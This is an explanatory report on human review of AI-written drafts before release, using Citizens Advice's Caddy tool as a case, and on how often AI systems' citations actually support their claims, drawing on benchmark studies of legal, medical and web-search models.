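# Human review of AI drafts before release, with required citations and refusal at low confidence

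## What it means to release an AI draft through a human reviewer

In human review before release, an AI system writes a draft and a person, the reviewer, must approve it before anyone else sees it. Approval releases the text to the client, patient, court or colleague who needs it. Hospitals, law firms, advice charities and public offices use versions of this process. Many of these systems must also cite sources in the draft, and must decline to write one when the answer is too uncertain or missing from the sources.

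Caddy is a well-documented example. It comes from Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice in England and Wales on issues such as benefits, debt and housing, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services. Trainee advisers with a difficult case used to message a supervisor and wait. As demand rose, there were too few experienced supervisors. A local Citizens Advice group in Greater Manchester built the first prototype in about four weeks to shorten the wait.

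### One question, from adviser to client

Suppose a client tells an adviser that her working hours have gone up and asks what happens to her benefits. The adviser is not sure, and types the question into the office's ordinary chat software. Caddy searches a short list of approved sources. In *Building Caddy*, a March 2025 question-and-answer page from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO), Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice named two of them: AdviserNet, the charity's reference library, and GOV.UK, the government's website. A language model, at that time Anthropic's Claude, then writes a draft answer with links to relevant pages.

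Caddy's draft goes only to a supervisor. According to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, the supervisor has a box for edits and two buttons, thumbs up and thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer along with any context the supervisor has added. After a thumbs down, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. The adviser then gives the client the answer in her own words, and the client never deals with Caddy. Release therefore means release to the adviser, who might still notice an error, though she asked the question because she did not know the answer.

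Citizens Advice and i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised trial in six local offices, with a control group of advisers who did not have the tool. The project summary, *Caddy*, reports that supervisors could pass on 80% of the responses without revision. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that writing, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes, down from about ten. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls, and that advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. Both figures are self-reported, and a wrong answer that a supervisor had approved would raise an adviser's confidence just as a right one would.

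The 80% is an approval rate. Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as an accuracy rate, writing that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times", which would follow only if supervisors approved every correct draft and no wrong one. Supervisors may rewrite a correct draft because it is clumsy or approve a wrong one because they miss the error. If 30 of 100 drafts were wrong, and supervisors approved 10 of those along with all 70 correct drafts, the approval rate would still be 80%, but one in eight approved answers would be wrong.

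A count of the wrong answers that supervisors approved would settle the matter, but none of the published accounts of the trial gives one. Someone would have to go back and grade the approved answers to get it. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* describes testing a tool's accuracy early in development, separately from the later trials of its impact, so i.AI may have figures of this kind for Caddy, though the trial results do not include them.

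The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK and now houses i.AI, has published more useful numbers for a different product, GOV.UK Chat. This product answers the public without a human reviewer. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, as graded by subject experts and automated tools, which implies an error rate of 10%. It also reports coverage of 88%, the share of questions within the service's scope that got an answer. To pass, an answer had to meet every standard for published government content, and many of the failed answers were correct but incomplete.

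By mid-2026 over 40 Citizens Advice offices were using Caddy. An i.AI page, *Building better frontline services*, reports a 90% approval rating from advisers. This measures their satisfaction with the answers they receive and is separate from the supervisors' 80%. The page also describes responses as going to human checks "when needed", whereas in the original design every response went to a supervisor. Some advisers had already asked during the pilot to approve low-risk answers themselves. The charity has reason to be careful about allowing this. In July 2026, Barrett and Beaumont wrote in *AI in advice and advocacy* that the charity's biggest question about AI was how to use it responsibly in a service where poor advice can have significant consequences.

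### Why the drafts contain errors

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others. It answers a question by generating likely continuations piece by piece. Developers train it further to make its answers helpful and, as far as they can, true. Its false sentences still sound as confident as its true ones. Actuaries at the UK's Government Actuary's Department call this "credible incorrectness"; the usual term in the field is "hallucination".

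Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucination is not mysterious. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that a model's rate of false output after the first stage of training is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows none, so a model that has seen it once or never has nothing to generalise from. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

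Later training ought to remove this habit, but Kalai and colleagues say it survives because of how developers score their models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to a further cause, because the people whose ratings shape a model's later training tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This matters in an advice office, where a question can easily contain a mistaken assumption.

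Researchers disagree about whether false output can be eliminated. The same 2026 paper cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could easily avoid false output if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are closer than they look, since the second system avoids false output by answering very few questions. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that models recalled facts better than a year earlier but still gave "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".

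Retrieval is the usual remedy, and Caddy relies on it. Before the model writes, a search program searches a chosen collection of documents for passages that seem to match the question. The software then gives the model those passages along with the question. The model now has something to cite, and its task is closer to summarising an open page than to answering from memory. Pearson told SCVO that the technique is relatively straightforward and cheap to set up.

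A system that answers from retrieved pages can still go wrong in several ways. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that GOV.UK Chat failed on some questions because the relevant page was too long, and that cutting pages into chunks risked losing context. The system also gave a few false answers presented as fact, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Caddy's pilot had trouble with vague questions too, and its two websites did not always cover specialised welfare and debt cases. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis extends to models with search. If the search returns nothing useful, training that rewarded guessing still favours a guess.

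### Where the reviewer stands

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for different arrangements, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. Under review before release, the draft stays unreleased in the supervisor's queue while the adviser waits.

Reviewing a finished draft differs from taking advice from a machine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied how people read X-ray films for cancer with a computer-based aid. The reader has the film and makes the decision about the patient herself, with or without the aid. A Caddy supervisor starts from a finished answer, and working the question out afresh takes extra effort, which the tool is meant to save. Findings about film readers may therefore not apply to supervisors.

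In monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which continuous automated tracking of the live service flags possible safety and quality problems for people to look at. If nobody looks, the answer stands, and the user may have acted on it already.

Auditing comes later still. The GOV.UK Chat team reads conversation logs and failed cases to find out what to improve. Auditing cannot help the person who got the bad answer, but it can produce the error counts that are missing for Caddy, so even an office that reviews every draft before release needs it.

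### The safety argument

The *Caddy* summary lists among its lessons that humans in the loop reduce the risk from hallucination. Spelled out for a system that also cites and declines, the argument has four premises:

1. Claims carry sources that support them. A claim is one checkable statement in a draft, and a source supports it if someone who read the cited passage would agree that it establishes the claim.
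2. The system declines when it is likely to be wrong.
3. Reviewers catch most of the errors that remain.
4. The three safeguards do not fail on the same cases.

If all four premises hold, few wrong answers reach anyone. The premises also depend on each other. Good citations make a draft easier to check, so a failure of the first premise weakens the third. The main threat to the third is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. The fourth premise usually goes unstated, but a service could have good evidence for the other three and still be wrong about how many wrong answers reach people.

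The total itself is a product of four numbers:

released errors = questions × coverage × error rate among drafts × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer approves with the error still in them. Suppose an office puts 1,000 questions to its system, which declines 200 and drafts answers to the other 800, for a coverage of 80%. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, a reviewer who misses half of those 40 releases 20 wrong answers. Without a reviewer, the miss rate is 100% and all 40 go out. GOV.UK Chat has no reviewer, and based on published figures, 88 of its answers per 1,000 in-scope questions are wrong or incomplete in some way.

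Halving any one of the last three numbers in the equation halves the released errors, but cutting coverage also leaves people without an answer. Lowering coverage is worthwhile only if the system declines the questions it would have got wrong, which also reduces the error rate among the remaining drafts. Nobody can calculate the released errors for Caddy, because the published results contain neither an error rate nor a miss rate.

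### When the hard cases defeat every safeguard

The equation is exact as long as the miss rate is for the wrong drafts the system actually produces. Organisations are more likely to have an average from another source, which can be badly misleading. For example, they may have planted known mistakes in a range of drafts and counted how many the reviewers found.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 questions are routine and half are hard. On routine questions 1% of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer misses 20% of the wrong ones. On hard questions 9% are wrong and the reviewer misses 80%. If the system declines equally often on both kinds, it writes 400 drafts of each. The overall error rate is still 5%, and a test with mistakes planted evenly across the drafts would still put the miss rate at 50%. But 36 of the 40 wrong drafts are hard ones, which the reviewer is bad at checking, and about 30 wrong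 answers get out instead of 20. How much the declining helps depends on where it falls:

| Which 200 questions the system declines | Drafts, routine and hard | Wrong drafts | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 routine, 100 hard | 400 and 400 | 40 | 30 |
| 200 hard | 500 and 300 | 32 | 23 |
| 200 routine | 300 and 500 | 48 | 37 |

Coverage is 80% in every row. In the last row, the system assigns low confidence to questions it can answer and high confidence to questions it cannot.

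Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, in an article about AI systems that write software and check it. For a question *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the draft is wrong and *t*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer misses the error. If, on any single question, a wrong draft and a miss are independent of each other, then the share of drafts that are wrong and get through is

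E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first part is the product of the two averages. The second part is the covariance, which is positive when reviewers tend to miss errors on the same questions that tend to produce wrong drafts. In the example with 400 drafts of each kind, the product is 2.5% of drafts and the covariance adds another 1.2%, which raises the number of wrong drafts that pass review from 20 to 30 out of 800.

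A client could get wrong advice even when every safeguard works as intended. Suppose a page in the approved collection omits a recent exception to a benefit rule. The search finds the page, and the draft cites it when stating the rule. The cited passage supports the claim, so nothing triggers a refusal. The supervisor clicks the link, reads the same page and approves the draft.

Decades ago, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of 27 independently written versions, with a million trials each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier that this happens because some inputs are harder for everybody. The same limit applies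 to adding a second reviewer. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), if two checkers each miss a fraction *p* of errors, together they miss *p*² when their misses are independent and *p* when their misses coincide completely. Two reviewers who each miss half the errors would therefore let through between a quarter and a half of them.

People and language models go wrong for different reasons. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of physicians and models on 2,133 written cases, in which human errors differed from model errors more than models' errors differed from one another. This favours a human reviewer over a second model. But they also cite breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI as well. Independence can also disappear once one party sees the other's answer. In 58 cases sampled from one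 trial, a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. With Caddy, the human goes second, and Ghanem argues that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a tool, hospitals have clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately and measure how often both are wrong. In their worked example, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71%. The hypothetical audit finds 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest rejecting a tool if the measured rate exceeds, say, 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. This test requires many cases. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass in only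 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues knew of no hospital that had published such a comparison on its own cases.

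## How systems are made to cite sources, and how often the citations hold up

The first premise of the safety argument is that claims have sources that support them. A link after a sentence does not establish this, because the linked page may be missing, be out of date, cover something else or contradict the sentence. Tests of citation quality differ in which of these faults they cover.

### Five properties of a citation

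Take an invented benefit, Rent Support, and a draft that tells an adviser: "The client can work up to 16 hours a week and keep her full Rent Support." The draft cites page 4 of the official guide. Ideally the source exists, it is on the topic, it supports the claim, it is suitable and current, and the model actually used it to write the sentence. Any one of these properties can fail while the other four hold:

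| Property | How it can fail by itself |
|---|---|
| Existence | The model read the right page but printed its address with a wrong digit, so the link leads nowhere. |
| Topic | The link leads to the council's page on parking permits, which gives the 16-hour rule in passing because permit discounts depend on it. |
| Support | The link leads to the right page of the current guide, which the model did read, but the limit there is 12 hours. |
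| Suitability | The link leads to last year's guide. The limit was 16 hours then and has changed since. |
| Use | The model wrote the sentence from memory, and the software found page 4 afterwards. |

The parking page is an odd source but a harmless one, since anyone who opens it will find the rule. Topic matters mainly because software can check it easily, and people then mistake a matching topic for support. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) tests topic and support separately. Its first check passes a claim if the cited document exists and covers the same subject, and later checks look for exaggeration. The page with the 12-hour limit would pass the first check. So would an answer from Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, that is described in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The answer presented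 a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

Whether a source is suitable depends on the question as well as the page. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough in law, because a source's authority varies with the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. Advice offices have the same problem when a page is right for Scotland but wrong for England.

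A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. A page that gives a 16-hour limit supports a claim about that limit whether the model read the page before writing, found it afterwards or never saw it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model that writes from retrieved passages and found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbot answers mix claims from cited pages, claims from search results that the answer never cites, and claims that match nothing retrieved and probably come from the model's memory. Claims of the last kind were the least accurate.

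A reviewer who opens the cited page can check a sentence equally well whether the citation was found before or after the sentence was written. But software that searches for a page that agrees with a finished sentence can pass over several that disagree. For example, if the model produces last year's limit from its training data, last year's guide will be the best match.

### Four designs for citing

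A model that writes references as ordinary text can invent them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. About a quarter of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. This rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, only 49.34% of citations on orthopaedic guidelines had every bibliographic detail right. The study did not check whether the correct citations supported the advice.

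Developers began training models to cite sources in 2021, when OpenAI built WebGPT, and DeepMind followed with GopherCite in 2022. Both models learned from people's ratings of answers with sources attached. Current systems use four main designs, often in combination.

**Retrieving before writing.** The software gives each retrieved passage an identifier and sends the passages to the model with a set of rules. *CITECHOICE* (2026) prints a typical set: use only the supplied sources, cite a source by identifier for every factual sentence, and say what is missing instead of guessing. The model writes the identifiers into its sentences, and the software turns them into links. Since the software knows which identifiers it supplied, it can reject all others and so ensure that every cited passage exists. The procedure does not ensure that a sentence agrees with the passage it cites.

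Citations hold up more often when the model sees more of each source. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write cited briefs on 63 research questions using a laptop. When the model saw 400 characters of each retrieved source, the sources supported 45% of its cited claims, and with 1,500 characters they supported 58%. The figure at 1,500 characters was also 58% when Chaganti gave the model the papers that human experts had cited on the same question, so better sources did not make it more faithful to them. Longer extracts did not help the model find the right papers, and it cited only about 40% of the right papers at any extract length. An office therefore has to test its search program separately from its model.

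Some systems add citations after a model has written the text. The software splits the text into statements, searches for documents on each one, and has a model pick the ones that support the statement. In *MedCite* (2025), a system for medical answers, the prompt for this step requests only the identifiers of supporting documents. It doesn't mention that there may be none, so the model may pick the closest match even if it doesn't support the statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of this design with citing during writing. The comparison found a consistent trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many of the citations are correct.

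If a system must copy the exact words it relies on, an ordinary text comparison will show whether those words are in the source. Anthropic sells developers a version of this that returns the character position of each cited passage. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces a filing with an error that this check would have caught. The lawyer cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, for a quotation that does not appear in the opinion.

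A genuine quotation can still mislead when it is taken out of context. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared snippets that two research systems had copied from web pages with the full pages. They found that 3.8% of one system's snippets and 6.4% of the other's had lost necessary context. These rates are low for this field, but quoting a source does not stop a model from claiming more in its own accompanying sentence than the quotation supports.

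A separate program can compare each sentence with its cited passage and delete, rewrite or flag for the reviewer any sentence the passage doesn't support. Its usefulness depends on how many bad citations it catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags. Verma measured both rates for thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of them at two settings. He altered real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number within the right case. The models caught 93% to 100% of substitutions from unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They missed wrong pages because those pages were on the right subject.

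Models that caught more citations to the wrong page generally also flagged more valid ones. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of wrong pages and flagged 4.1% of valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and flagged 34.9%. If 10 of 100 citations pointed to the wrong page, Opus 4.6 would flag about four of them and about four valid citations, while GPT-4o would flag about six and about 31 valid citations. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page itself increased both catches and false alarms. Some of the misses may be harmless, since a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same point. Three legal analysts who judged a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

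A checker that can run its own searches does better. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 check 1,300 excerpts, many with planted errors, using legal databases. It found 84.4% of the errors, in an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines finding errors and avoiding false alarms, was 55.0%, which implies that only about four in ten of its flags were right. Wrong page numbers were again the hardest errors to find, and GPT-5 caught 52.8% of them.

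Chaganti tried dropping unsupported claims, rewriting them and giving them new citations. All three repairs raised the share of cited claims that had support, but they also lost citations to the right papers. A combined measure of support and coverage stayed at about 0.19 with each repair. A checker of this kind can remove errors from a draft, but it can't add material that the search missed.

### Citation recall and precision

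The usual scores come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues published in 2023:

citation recall = claims that their cited passages fully support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that contribute to support ÷ all citations

For recall, the judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together. For precision, a citation counts if the claim has full support and the passage either supports it alone or is needed alongside the others. The Rent Support draft might contain four claims and six citations:

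| Claim | Cited pages | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client can work up to 16 hours a week and keep her full Rent Support. | 4 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Her son's apprenticeship hours do not count towards the limit. | 7, 9 | Only together: page 7 exempts children in training, and page 9 classes apprenticeships as training | 2 of 2 |
| She must report new hours within 14 days. | 12, 13 | Page 12 does; page 13 adds only a phone number | 1 of 2 |
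| A late report costs £50. | 15 | No: page 15 mentions a penalty but no amount | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

Either score can rise while the draft gets worse. If the system removes the citation from the £50 claim, precision rises to 80% and recall stays at 75%, but the supervisor no longer has a page to check it against. If the system deletes the claim altogether, recall rises to 100%, but the client gets no warning of the penalty.

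For the same reason, neither score falls when a draft omits an exception. Recall counts only the claims in the draft, and precision counts only its citations. Suppose people who receive a disability supplement may work only 12 hours, and the client receives one. If this exception is on page 5 and the draft leaves it out, page 4 still supports the first claim.

If the exception is on page 4 itself, a strict judge could object that the claim is too broad, but many would let it pass. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) grades citations on a five-level scale and gives an answer that omits a critical qualifier the second-highest grade, which counts as a pass. In *InsightRAG* (2026), the judge labels an overstated claim "partially supported", but the published rate counts partial and full support together. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) uses stricter instructions, which require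 the evidence to establish the claim along with any numbers, units or qualifiers in it. Even these instructions direct the judge to the qualifiers the claim contains, while the problem here is a missing qualifier.

### How automatic judges decide, and how far people agree with them

Checking hundreds of thousands of citations by hand is impractical, so most studies use a program to check them. One kind is a small model trained on pairs of texts to estimate the probability that the first establishes the second. Chaganti counted a claim as supported when this probability was at least 0.5. Moving the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the scores but not the comparisons between set-ups. The other kind is a general language model that is given written instructions, the claim and the source, and returns a label.

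Researchers test a judge by having people label the same examples. They often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Seo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.525 between ALCE's judge and human labelers, and 0.858 for their own judge, GPT-4o mini, on 200 examples. Hirsch and colleagues set a harder task with six labels, and their judge matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences, for a kappa of 0.62. The human labelers' kappa with one another was only 0.71 before a third person settled their disagreements, so a judge could hardly have done much better. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they give no agreement rate.

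A model can show high agreement on ordinary examples and still judge difficult ones poorly. GPT-4o mini was also among the models Verma tested, and on court opinions it rejected 43.7% of valid citations and accepted about 40% of the wrong pages. Court opinions are harder to judge than most web pages, and Seo and colleagues did validate the judge on their own material. But they warn that their absolute figures might change with a different judge, and they put more weight on the comparisons between models.

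### Tests of models with web search

Seo and colleagues used this judge to build a dataset called CITETRACE. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects from law and medicine to cookery, and put each to ten models with web search in March and April 2026. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, and Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro. The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. Their software could not fetch many of the cited pages, mostly because websites blocked it, which left 761,495 citations to grade.

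Of these, 30.6% distorted their source. In most of the failures (24.5% of all cases), the source supported nothing in the passage that cited it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, 12.3%, and the worst model failed on 44.9%.

The 30.6% leaves out some serious errors. An answer that reverses its source, or states a hedged claim as certain, gets the middle score on the scale, which counts as a pass. The figure may also be unfair to some models. Anthropic's and Google's systems mark exactly which text a citation covers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers used a two-sentence window around each citation marker, which may include claims the source wasn't meant to support. Seo and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in faithfulness to the provider, but some of that could come from this difference in method.

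They also graded suitability, using a table in which experts had rated each type of source for each subject. A personal blog might be suitable for a recipe but not for a drug dose. Overall, 27.1% of citations failed, rising to 38.3% in medicine, law and finance. Models that did well on suitability often did badly on faithfulness, and vice versa. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but distorted 42.3%, whereas Haiku 4.5 distorted few but chose unsuitable sources for 30.1%. An office like Citizens Advice, which decides in advance what its system may search, has already dealt with much of the suitability problem, so it can choose a model for its faithfulness.

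An answer with many citations is more likely to contain a bad one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 distorted 13.1% of its citations, but it gave nearly 13 per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one distortion. Across all kinds of failure, the share of answers with at least one bad citation ranged from 71.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok. Readers can seldom tell from an answer's wording whether its citations are sound. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. The Claude models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully, while the Perplexity and Google models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed.

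Onweller and colleagues tested fourteen models on research questions that require many sources, drawn from a set of 130. For each citation they asked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Results for eight of the models show how far apart the three measures are:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
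|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's citations failed to support the facts, but a supervisor who clicked a few links to see whether they opened on a sensible page would be satisfied. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5.

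These support rates are probably a little low, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counted unclear cases as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both studies tested, failed on 13.1% of citations in CITETRACE and 41.3% here. The studies also used different questions, but a gap that wide means that a vendor's "citation accuracy" figure can't be interpreted without knowing the questions, the unit of text and the pass mark.

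Citations also became less reliable when models were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on how many times two models could call their search tools. With a limit of two calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With ten calls, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 45.9%. With 150, the rate was 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. A short benefits question answered from a handful of pages most resembles the two-call condition, so an advice office might expect a rate closer to 80%, with about one claim in five still unsupported.

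### Where research agents lose their sources

One explanation for the decline is that long research tasks pass information through many steps. In a typical system, one model condenses web pages, another writes notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues traced citation mistakes through three such systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 research tasks.

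They compared each sentence with the material given to the model that wrote it, not with the original web pages. They classed a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in that material supported it, and as reliance on uncited input if the support came from notes without a citation. The other two errors were failing to pass on any citations and passing on too few. When a sentence in the final report was faulty, they repeated the comparison at each earlier step in turn until they found where the fault began.

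Models that condensed one document at a time made mistakes between 0.9% and 14.9% of the time, depending on the system. AI-Q's search component made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences when it summarised several documents at once, and the model that wrote notes from its results made them in 70.8%. In the finished reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

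In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the models below it. Most of the orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations, and about 30% were hallucinations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model throughout, had worse errors, 95% of which were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attributed to a page that did not contain it.

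Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. They gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the notes, and separately told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%, a modest gain given standard errors of three to four points on each score. Precision also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The extracts are more interesting for anyone building a drafting tool because they remove a layer of paraphrase between the source and the claim.

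### Legal and medical products

LexisNexis, which sells research tools to lawyers, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to *Legal RAG Hallucinations*. A company could technically keep that promise by linking every citation to a real document, even if the document did not support the answer. In a preregistered test described in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), commercial legal tools with retrieval gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. General-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time, so retrieval and a legal database clearly helped. The test dates from 2024 and, as LLRX notes, does not cover two products released in 2025, Westlaw's CoCounsel and Lexis's Protégé.

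*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports the experience of a public defender who asked the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The defender said the answers sounded reasonable, but the cases cited often did not contain the legal principle they were cited for.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared three newer legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products and ChatGPT were both about 80% accurate. The legal products scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid authority, though ChatGPT, which searches the open web, did better on questions that needed the latest guidance. The citation score reflects whether a source was suitable more than whether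 it supported the claim. To keep the products anonymous, Vals AI removed links to their private databases, so graders could not click through to those sources. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have kept weaker products out of the results.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested more directly whether cited pages support the statements that cite them, using 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. An automatic judge compared 12,175 statements with the pages they cited and found support for 47.1%. The rate was 52.2% on the simplest questions and 46.3% on the most complex. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Wu and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

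Doctors' preferences are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on every measure, most clearly on source quality. But those in the main comparison saw the answers without the citations, so their ratings of source quality cannot reflect what the sources contained. They also agreed with one another on verifiability barely more often than by chance. A smaller group that saw the citations reached similar conclusions. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the surveys.

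GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest models in any of these studies, but the physicians only ranked them and did not measure how often their citations supported their claims. The newest models with a measured rate of support are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Those may cite more faithfully, but the scores of successive models so far give no reason to assume that they do.

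### What a citation requirement rules out

The first premise is false as a general statement about systems that cite. Requiring citations can rule out invented sources if the software accepts only the identifiers it supplied and tests every link before the reviewer sees the draft. Exact quotation also rules out invented quotations, and a closed, up-to-date collection removes most unsuitable sources. None of these measures ensures that the cited page supports the sentence. In the tests above, an eighth to more than half of citations failed to do so, even with capable models. Drafts can also still omit exceptions or repeat mistakes in the sources.

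The premise is closest to true when each claim rests on one short passage from one document, as in the single-document steps that Hirsch and colleagues examined. Even then, small failure rates add up. If sources support 95% of claims and failures are independent, a five-claim draft is fully supported 77% of the time. At 80% per claim, this falls to 33%. A supervisor who opens only one or two of the five links will often approve a draft with an unsupported claim in it.

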